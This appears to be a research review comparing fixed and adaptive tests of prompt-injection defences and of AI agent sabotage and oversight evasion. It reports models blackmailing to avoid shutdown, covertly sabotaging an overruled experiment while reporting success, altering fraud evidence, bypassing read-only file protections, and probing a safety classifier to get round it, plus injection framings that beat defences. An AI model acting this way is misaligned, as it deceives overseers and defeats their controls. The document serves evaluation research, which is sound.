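The successful injections show why many of these defences failed. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request to keep the agent focused on it. One injection that beat it presented the attacker's steps as a credential check that the agent had to complete before carrying out the request. An agent more focused on the request therefore has more reason to comply. An injection that passed the Protect AI filter looked like an office policy on logging calendar changes. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block many harmless notes.

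In the attack on Data Sentinel, the model's task was to judge the sentiment of a text, and the attacker had to make it classify the text as spam or not spam instead. The successful injection described sentiment as one of the signals for spotting spam, so the switch looked like part of the assigned task.

### What the fixed template missed

Nasr and colleagues ran one of AgentDojo's templates and their genetic search on the same 80 cases, which allows a closer comparison. These are the results for two of the four models:

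| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
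| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. An evaluator who used only this template would have concluded that the model was safe and would have had no way to compare the defences. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% to 81% of cases with one.

The 1% figure for Spotlighting comes from adding it to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. With no added defence, the template succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the template's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

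PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this partial resistance if developers tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

Better wording and a few extra attempts may explain much of the search's advantage on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Spotlighting, half of the successful searches on that model needed no more than 14 queries. The attacker model writes eight candidates at a time, so if the program tests each batch in full, the fourteenth query falls in the second batch. At least half of the successes would then have needed at most one round of feedback. On GPT-5 Mini, the median was between 38 and 110 queries, depending on the defence, which leaves more room for feedback to matter.

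### People against the search program

Human participants and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of tasks, model and defence. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. People also needed fewer queries, with the best participant using as few as 50.

The 100% figure combines the results of all the participants. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect the search would improve considerably with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot between runs.

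The share of submissions that worked is again a poor guide. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% worked with the Spotlighting defence and 28.8% without it, but the defence is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

### What the twelve results don't cover

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They gave their attacks large budgets and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They also tested each defence the way its original paper did, so the results don't rank all twelve defences.

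The twelve defences tested did not include one important type, "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides which tools to call before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't add a tool call to a finished plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems can do fewer kinds of task, because an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. The finding that adaptive attacks beat all twelve defences therefore applies to agents that still choose their actions after reading untrusted text.

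### A smaller gap, measured on different cases

He and colleagues tested seven of the same defences with smaller budgets and models. For each defence, they compared the most successful of five fixed templates with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. With Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across the defences was 21.7% for the templates and 41.8% for the adaptive attacks. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

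The Qwen results show large differences between defences:

| Defence | Best fixed template (420 cases) | Best adaptive attack (40 cases) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | +11.3 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | +6.8 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | +2.0 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | +26.3 |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | +44.3 |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | +16.4 |
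| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | +24.0 |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | +20.5 |

The three defences that did best against the templates all had gaps of more than 20 points. PIGuard went from one of the safest to one of the weakest. He et al. argue that such defences recognise the form of known injections, so an attacker can get past them by expressing the same instruction differently.

However, the two columns of results come from different cases. Because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, all chosen because a simple template had already fooled the undefended model. This selection probably raises the adaptive rates, but they don't report how the five fixed templates did on those 40 cases, which would show whether it does.

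In principle, the choice of cases could explain even the largest gap. The best template got past PIGuard in 24 of 420 cases. If all 24 were among the chosen 40, its success rate on those cases would be 60%, higher than the best adaptive attack's 50%. That is an extreme assumption, but it is consistent with the published numbers.

Comparing defended and undefended models on the same cases is a better check, because easier cases should raise both failure rates, so the choice of cases should matter less. Relative to the undefended model, the seven defences reduced the success of the best fixed template by 53% on average, but that of the best adaptive attack by only 27%. With Llama, the reductions were 59% and 32%.

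Averaging over the attacks instead of taking the best one leads to the same conclusion. On the undefended Qwen model, fixed templates succeeded 33.3% of the time and adaptive attacks 32.1%. With the seven defences, these averages fell to 12.9% and 23.9%. The defences seem to help less against adaptive attacks, but the 20-point gap is probably too large. If the defences reduced the 46.2% for the undefended model by only 27%, the result would be about 34%, or 12 points above the rate for fixed templates.

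There is also reason to think the adaptive attacks could have done better. On the undefended model, at least one of six simple templates had succeeded in each of the 40 cases, so an attacker who tried all six would have succeeded in all 40. The best adaptive attack succeeded in 23.

### A defence that held

He et al. also built a defence, RETA, which trains the agent to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. Another model generates the training attacks, and it gets one reward for succeeding and another for using strategies that earlier attacks didn't cover.

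RETA kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. TAP, a population search called Strategy, and a genetic search modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues all search for attack text. The other three attacks (AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith) train an attacker model with reinforcement learning. The genetic search succeeded most often, on 3 of 40 cases with Qwen and 2 of 40 with Llama.

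This is a good result, but the test was easier than the one that the twelve defences failed:

- The genetic search had 200 queries per case instead of 800, and no attack had more than 260.
- The genetic search's instructions described the target as an AgentDojo agent but didn't explain how RETA works, although such knowledge had helped against MELON.
- No human testers took part.
- With 3 successes in 40 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

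Under adaptive attack, though, the Qwen agent completed fewer of its users' tasks with RETA (55.8%) than with MetaSecAlign (69.2%). In some of the remaining security failures, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway.

An experiment with partial versions of RETA shows that a fixed test can reveal little about improvements to a strong defence. A version trained on the varied attacks, but without the reasoning step and the combined rewards, let through 4.2% of fixed attacks, while the full version let through 2.9%. Under the genetic search, the rates were 17.5% for the partial version and 7.5% for the full one.

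### What laboratories report

Developers now publish prompt-injection results by type of product and number of attempts. VentureBeat reported these results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

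In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports both kinds of test and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. The extra safeguards in the table include probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the safeguards also include a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with extra safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with extra safeguards |
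|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, frozen attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

On coding tasks, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the stronger attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. The probes would help most against an attacker who gets only a few attempts.

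Anthropic also used a fixed benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For coding alone, it was 0.3% with fifteen attempts. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, it was 9.2% with fifteen attempts, and against most others it was between 24% and 53%.

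The benchmark replays fixed attacks that people originally wrote while watching how other models responded. Gray Swan picked the ones that transferred well between models. Models used in the competitions tend to do worse because some of the attacks were tailored to them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of the comparison.

Fable 5.1 thus looks almost immune to injections in coding tasks on the fixed benchmark, but fails in most scenarios against the trained attackers. The number of attempts can't explain this difference. The attack success rate for coding on the fixed benchmark was 0.3% with fifteen attempts, so it can't have been higher with one, while 9.26% of the earlier trained attacker's individual attempts succeeded, as did 56.87% of the stronger one's. However, the fixed benchmark uses different scenarios, and Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios that it used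 for the test.

The coding results also don't measure Fable 5.1's resistance on its own, because the product passes a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk. In the test with the earlier trained attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests. Every success by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The combined rate for both models is still the relevant one for users, because an attacker faces the whole product.

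This arrangement allows the two kinds of test to be compared on one model. When Opus 4.8 answered, attacks from the fixed benchmark succeeded once in 1,653 runs (0.06%), while the earlier trained attacker succeeded 9.77% of the time.

### Changing the attacker changes the ranking

Four Claude models faced both of the trained coding attackers. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning turned on and without probes:

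| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 was more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 to the earlier attacker, but it was the least resistant of the four models to the stronger one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. A low attack success rate from an adaptive test can therefore become outdated, just as one from a fixed test can. The lack of successful attacks in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 may be due as much to the limits of the attacker used at the time as to the model's resistance.

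It is also unclear how adaptive these attackers were. Anthropic says they refine their attacks by interacting with models. But for the earlier coding test, Gray Swan trained the attacker against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. That attacker could write new text for every attempt, but it was still a fixed adversary by the definition used here unless it also used the new model's responses to choose its next attempt. The browser attacks were certainly fixed, because the testers developed them against Claude Opus 4.7 and then replayed them on newer models.

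Anthropic considers the coding and computer-use tests deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setting in which an agent will read their text, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But attackers can avoid much of the risk of detection by rehearsing on their own copy of a product. Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes.

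## Is a similar gap documented for sabotage by AI agents and evasion of oversight?

No published study seems to have kept a sabotage scenario constant and varied only whether the tester adapts, so the size of the adaptivity gap appears to be unmeasured. Agents have misbehaved in both scripted and adaptive tests, but those tests differ in many other ways. The gap is also harder to measure for sabotage than for jailbreaks, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better in it.

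### Two loops instead of one

The evaluator attacks the model in a jailbreak test, but in a sabotage test the model may be the adversary, and its targets are the people and programs that check its work. The evaluator sets up a situation in which the model could do harm and observes what it does.

Here there are two loops, the tester's and the model's, and each can be open or closed. The tester may follow a script or adapt to the model. The model may act without learning how its overseers react, or it may try another way when blocked. For example, an agent may need to change a file it has no permission to edit. If the tester wrote all the user's messages in advance, the tester's loop is open, but the agent can still read the error message and try a different command, so its own loop is closed.

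Tests on a real computer don't quite fit the definition, because the computer responds to whatever the agent types. But nobody chooses those responses to cause a failure, so it makes sense to call the test fixed if the tester decided everything else beforehand.

### Fixed scenarios

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study tested models from multiple developers in invented scenarios, and in some of them the models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In a test like this, the evaluator writes the scenario, including the documents the agent will find and an opportunity to do harm, and counts how often the agent takes that opportunity.

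*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with new storylines. In one, the model is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It learns from messages in its workspace that it objected to an experiment, that the project lead overruled it, and that the experiment starts that night. An auditor model runs the simulation, so the details can vary while the storyline stays fixed.

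A judge model classifies each run by the strongest unauthorised step the agent took. In covert sabotage, the agent secretly changes the work and presents it as normal. In a disclosed intervention, it blocks or changes the experiment but tells the team. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions.

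In another storyline, the founder of a failed startup asks the agent to help hide a payment to himself from investors. The judge counts the runs in which the agent alters company records that could be evidence against him. Each model had 20 runs of each storyline:

| Model | Experiment: any unauthorised intervention | Experiment: covert sabotage | Fraud: altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 | 6 |
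| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 1 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Grok 4.3 looks like one of the safest models in the first storyline and one of the worst in the second, so either storyline alone would give a misleading impression of it. It may follow orders more than the other models do, which would keep it from sabotage but lead it to help commit fraud.

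The number of runs is also small, so a model that never sabotages the experiment in 20 runs could still sabotage it up to about 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models.

The storylines also resemble frozen attacks. Lynch and colleagues developed the experiment storyline by trying versions on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then ran the finished version on all the models. A low sabotage rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for a version that would work on it. But tailoring doesn't guarantee a high rate, since Opus 4.5 never covertly sabotaged the experiment.

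Fixed tests are good at isolating a cause. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds, for which the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that future models would be trained not to behave like the transcripts labeled "non-compliant", Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said this about transcripts labeled "compliant" instead, it did so 3.3% of the time. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence explains the difference. This would have been much harder to establish with an auditor that wrote new material for each run.

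### How an automated auditor works

Automated auditors replace most of the script with a model that reacts to the target. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. An audit involves an auditor model, a target and a judge:

1. **Instructions.** A researcher describes a situation to explore, such as an agent that finds a way to weaken its own safeguards.
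2. **Set-up.** The auditor writes the target's system prompt, defines its tools and sends the first message.
3. **Probing.** The target replies or calls a tool. The auditor makes up the tool's result, or the user's next message, based on what the target did.
4. **Going back.** If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind to an earlier point and try another branch. The target has no memory of the abandoned one.
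5. **Scoring.** The judge reads the transcripts and scores them from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder to recognise.

The behavioural audits in Anthropic's system cards work similarly but on a larger scale. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 investigations, two for each of about 1,600 scenario descriptions. Each investigation could include dozens of conversations, and the auditor could write replies in the target's name or give the target real tools on an isolated computer. Another 163 scenarios started from real work sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine Anthropic or its safety work.

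The judge scores every transcript on several dozen qualities, many of them unrelated to the scenario, so the average scores are hard to interpret on their own and are mainly useful for comparing models. Opus 5 was Anthropic's best-behaved model on this audit when it was released. Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour.

Petri is designed to discover problems, while Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, measures how common a known problem is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages: a model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might elicit it, plays them out with the target, and passes the transcripts to a judge. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. Bloom adapts to the target's replies but can't rewind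 the conversation.

To check that Bloom detects real differences, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to make ordinary models show one of ten odd behaviors. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten prompted models from the same model without the prompt. The tenth prompt told the model to promote itself, which it did about as often without the prompt. But the results depended on which model played out the scenarios. For one behavior, the difference was about one point when GPT-5 played them out and about six points with other models.

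### The missing comparison

To measure the adaptivity gap here, a study would have to run each scenario both with prewritten user messages and with an auditor that responds to the target. Bloom's static mode sends every model identical prompts, but it only supports single-turn tests, so it can't run the prewritten version of a long agent task.

The closest available result is in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which compares Petri audits of up to 30 turns in a single conversation with audits of 235 turns in which the auditor could rewind. The longer audits typically produced five to nine branches. For all three targets, the most concerning branch was worse than the single conversation.

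However, the auditor reads the target's replies in both versions. The longer version also has nearly eight times as many turns and counts only the worst branch. If each of eight branches had an independent 10% chance of a serious failure, at least one would fail in 57% of audits, even if the auditor learned nothing by going back.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, come closer to separating the effect of knowing the target from the effect of having better ideas. They gave Petri auditors transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, which amounts to feedback from earlier sessions. They measured reward hacking, here the use of unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Reward-hacking scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10.

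But most of the increase also appeared when the auditor got only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which contains nothing about how that target behaves. Knowing what to try seems to have helped more than knowing how the target had responded. The comparison can't show how much feedback matters during an audit, because every auditor could still adapt as it went. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed the same behaviour differently, and they found no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

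The choice of auditor can matter even more. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares its own auditor with Petri on harmful tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both auditors hold live conversations, but Petri reached a harm score of 12.9, compared with ANCHOR's 82.1, even with the same tasks and a stronger auditor model than before. The paper attributes the difference to ANCHOR's specially trained auditor and the software around it. Any measured gap between open-loop and closed-loop tests would therefore depend on the auditor, as it did on the attacker in jailbreak tests.

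Low failure rates also mean that even a well-designed comparison would need a great many runs to detect a gap. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reproduces, Opus 5 never compromised safety research on its own initiative, and it rarely continued when the institute placed it partway through a transcript in which it was already doing so.

### When the agent adapts to its overseers

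There is better evidence that agents react to obstacles, although much of it concerns agents that are too eager to finish a task rather than ones that intend harm. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions short and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. In one scenario, the agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only. Across three models, the agents tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. When one method failed, they often tried another, and in one run Kimi K3 tried six methods.

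A model might take a read-only file for a mistake rather than a rule, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with an explicit instruction not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then made no attempts to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 sessions. This suggests that most of the original failures came from misreading the situation, at least for the first two models.

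Agents have also adapted to automated oversight in real use. Anthropic describes a case in which a safety classifier wrongly blocked a code change by an early version of Opus 5. The agent ran the classifier on parts of the change to find out what had triggered it, then worked around the problem. By the definition used here, the agent was an adaptive adversary targeting the classifier. Anthropic saw attempts to circumvent classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term strategy to evade oversight.

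SHADE-Arena tests ability rather than inclination, because it instructs an agent to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor model's suspicion. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 attempted the side task in nearly every run but was one of the least stealthy models tested. The monitor reviews the whole run, so the result is little evidence of how an agent would perform if it could see the monitor's verdicts and adjust.

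In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in one company's monitoring of its own agents. None of the studies of agent behavior described here compares agents that can see how their overseers react with agents that can't, so they don't measure how much this feedback helps the agent either.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent can also react to signs that someone is testing it. In one of Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner. In its reasoning, it called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour would be. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse in real use.

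Anthropic looked for such an effect by weakening patterns in Mythos 5's internal activity that the company associates with awareness of a test. The clearest result came from weakening a pattern linked to behaving differently when observed, which made the model mention tests less often and misbehave somewhat more. But weakening two other patterns had smaller and less consistent effects, and weakening some unrelated patterns raised misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so the experiment is only modest evidence that recognising a test improves the model's behaviour.

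Other results point the opposite way. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite *Gram*, a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. In the scenario about the overruled experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment more often than any other model and also suspected a test most often. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced this suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion may not have made much difference.

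If agents do behave better when they recognise a test, an adaptive test could find fewer failures than a fixed one, because each new message gives the auditor another chance to make a mistake that reveals the test.

### Are scripted or adaptive tests easier to recognise?

No direct comparison seems to exist here either. The available evidence suggests that using real material matters more than whether the tester adapts.

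Lim and Neo had a judge model compare audit transcripts with real coding sessions and pick the more realistic one. The judge picked scenarios that the auditor invented from scratch in 29% of comparisons, and the auditor's continuations of real sessions in 42%, almost the same as the 43% for the original sessions. Both kinds of audit were adaptive. The agent showed signs of suspecting a test in only 5 of the 900 continued sessions, and never said so outright.

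An adaptive tester can therefore be hard to spot, at least for a few exchanges. But the judge also read the real part of each continued session, which may have made weaknesses in the rest harder to notice. The approach also had a drawback, because the auditor sometimes never gave the agent an opportunity to misbehave, so some apparently good behaviour meant little. For example, in a scenario about misusing a colleague's login, some agents never came across the login.

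Real material can also make a script more convincing. LURE replays real sessions and adds one test request at the end, which Ahlqvist and colleagues describe as approaching the realism of genuine conversations. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of ordinary runs but 2.8% of runs that continued a prepared transcript. The two tests differ in other ways, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

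Auditors can also use adaptation to make a test more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each move, while a copy of the target criticised them and chose the most convincing. When audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were compared with real conversations and judged on realism, this raised the audits' win rate from 10% to 26%. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose only from 2% to 7%. The longer audits with rewinding found more concerning behaviour but were less realistic, so the best method for finding failures may not be the best for disguising a test.

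Greater realism had mixed effects on behaviour. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, concerning behaviour increased for three of the four targets but decreased for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, but the realistic audits lacked the blunt cues that led to them. In a separate Anthropic study, giving auditors real system prompts, tools and code raised the share of comparisons won from 4.6% to 32.8% without significantly changing the rate of reward hacking.

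If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. Opus 5 rarely mentioned being tested, but when the UK AI Security Institute asked it to tell real sessions from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time. A dangerous task may also reveal that a session is a test, however realistic the setting. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks that matter most, so a model would have good reason to be suspicious. If it would be just as suspicious of the same situation in real use, the test could still predict its behaviour. Anthropic can't yet check this, because it has no reliable source of comparable real cases.

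## How much of the gap comes from feedback itself?

Feedback helps the attacker in most experiments that isolate it, but the benefit ranges from nothing to about 40 percentage points. These experiments give two attackers the same requests and number of attempts, but let only one see the results of its attempts. Few studies do this; most compare a fixed attack with an adaptive one that also differs in other ways.

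Six things tend to change together:

- The attacker gets more attempts, often dozens or hundreds instead of one.
- The wording improves, because a model or a person writes a new prompt for each request instead of filling in a template.
- The attacker may be a better writer, which made a large difference in the CART experiments.
- The attacker may know how the defence works, as in the stronger attack on MELON.
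- The conversation may be longer, which gives the target more chances to fail.
- The attacker sees feedback, such as the target's replies or a judge's scores.

### What retrying does on its own

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, even though the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

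In one experiment, Llama 2 7B received the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no change in wording. The strictest judge found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies it found at least one success for half the requests. A rough check by hand put that figure at 42%. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, partly because some replies were incoherent. Retrying also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies would flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 63% of the time.

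Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that simply repeating a request can rival sophisticated attacks. Sending each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with highly random sampling, succeeded for 83% of requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts each, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts per request and the other had one.

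The retry formula can overestimate what retrying achieves if the success rate is an average over different requests. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average is 5%, but 15 attempts would succeed on about 40% of the requests, not 54%. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that repeating prompt injections 25 times raised the average success rate over five tasks from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, the result would have been almost 100%. For this reason, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success probability.

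How much retrying helps also depends on what the attacker varies. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested two versions of best-of-N, an attack that tries many variants of a request until one works. Against a defended Llama 3.1 8B, going from one attempt to 100 raised the success rate by 62.3 percentage points for the code-based version, but by only 3.0 points for the version that altered individual characters.

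Matching the number of attempts can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed template, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, with an adaptive attack that keeps rephrasing the request. Against Vicuna 7B, the adaptive attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, and the template on 32% with one. When both were limited to five replies, the template succeeded on 66% and the adaptive attack on 16%. The adaptive attack also ran one search instead of five separate ones in the second comparison, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Each figure comes from a single run.

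### Fifteen rounds in Security Arena

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes Security Arena, a benchmark with some of the most useful controls in this literature. Its 21 scenarios are mostly prompt injections and data leaks. In each scenario, the target has a job to do, the attacker writes part of the text the target reads, and a program checks the output for a specific failure. In one, the target decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes an author's rebuttal to get a weak paper in. In another, the target is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password.

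Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. Each pairing played five contests per scenario, for 945 in total. A contest lasted up to 15 rounds and ended when the attacker first succeeded. The attacker kept a record of its earlier inputs, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback, while the target started every round in a new session, so each round was one attempt.

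These are the shares of contests that the attackers had won by each round:

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

An evaluator who stopped after one round would have found 3 failures instead of 108, and the success rate was still rising at round 15. The first-round rate is low partly because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

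The choice of attacker mattered too. Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. In a separate competition, every entrant had to use the same model, gpt-oss-20b, but could write their own software around it. The best and worst attackers' success rates still differed by 23.3 percentage points.

### Could retries explain the increase?

The attackers won 3 of the 945 contests in the first round. If every later round had been an independent repeat of the first, they would have won about 5% of contests by round 15, less than half the observed 11.4%. But with only three wins, the true first-round rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9%. At those rates, the attackers would win between 1.6% and 13% of contests over 15 independent rounds, a range that includes the observed figure.

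The timing of the wins is more informative. If the rounds were independent repeats, the first would produce the most wins on average, because each win removes a contest from later rounds. Instead, 3 wins came in round one and 32 in rounds two and three. Independent repeats would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand times.

The later attempts were therefore better than the first, but feedback may not be the reason. An attacker that knows it has 15 rounds might start with a cautious probe and save its best ideas for later, and the author of a fixed list could do the same. Separating the two explanations requires an attacker that gets all 15 attempts but can't see the results.

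### Hiding the history

Jain and colleagues ran this control on three scenarios, with Opus and GPT-5.4 as both attackers and targets. With 15 attempts per contest, attackers that could see the history won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won 0 of 36. Two of the 13 wins may not reflect real failures, because the target had approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

This 36-percentage-point difference is an adaptivity gap as defined here, because the tasks, number of attempts and scoring were the same. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few contests the true gap could be from about 19 to 52 points.

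The control probably overstates the average gap across the benchmark. In the main experiment, attackers won 19 of 60 contests (32%) with the same pairings and three scenarios, compared with 11.4% overall. Feedback can't have added more than 11.4 percentage points across all 945 contests, since that was the entire success rate. The benefit also depended on the attacker, with Opus winning 11 of the 13 contests.

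The control also hid the attacker's own earlier attempts, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback together. An attacker that can't see its own attempts may send nearly the same prompt 15 times, whereas someone writing a fixed list would make sure the prompts differed. The scorer's feedback also included what the automatic check had found in the reply, which a real attacker might not know. The result is good evidence that the history as a whole helped on these scenarios, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from reading the replies.

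### A target that remembers

In a second control, Jain and colleagues varied whether the target remembered earlier rounds and whether the attacker's instructions were written for a target that did. Opus was the attacker, and each combination had 54 contests across three scenarios:

| Attacker's instructions | Target without memory | Target with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a target without memory | 57.4% | 31.5% |
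| Written for a target with memory | 3.7% | 14.8% |

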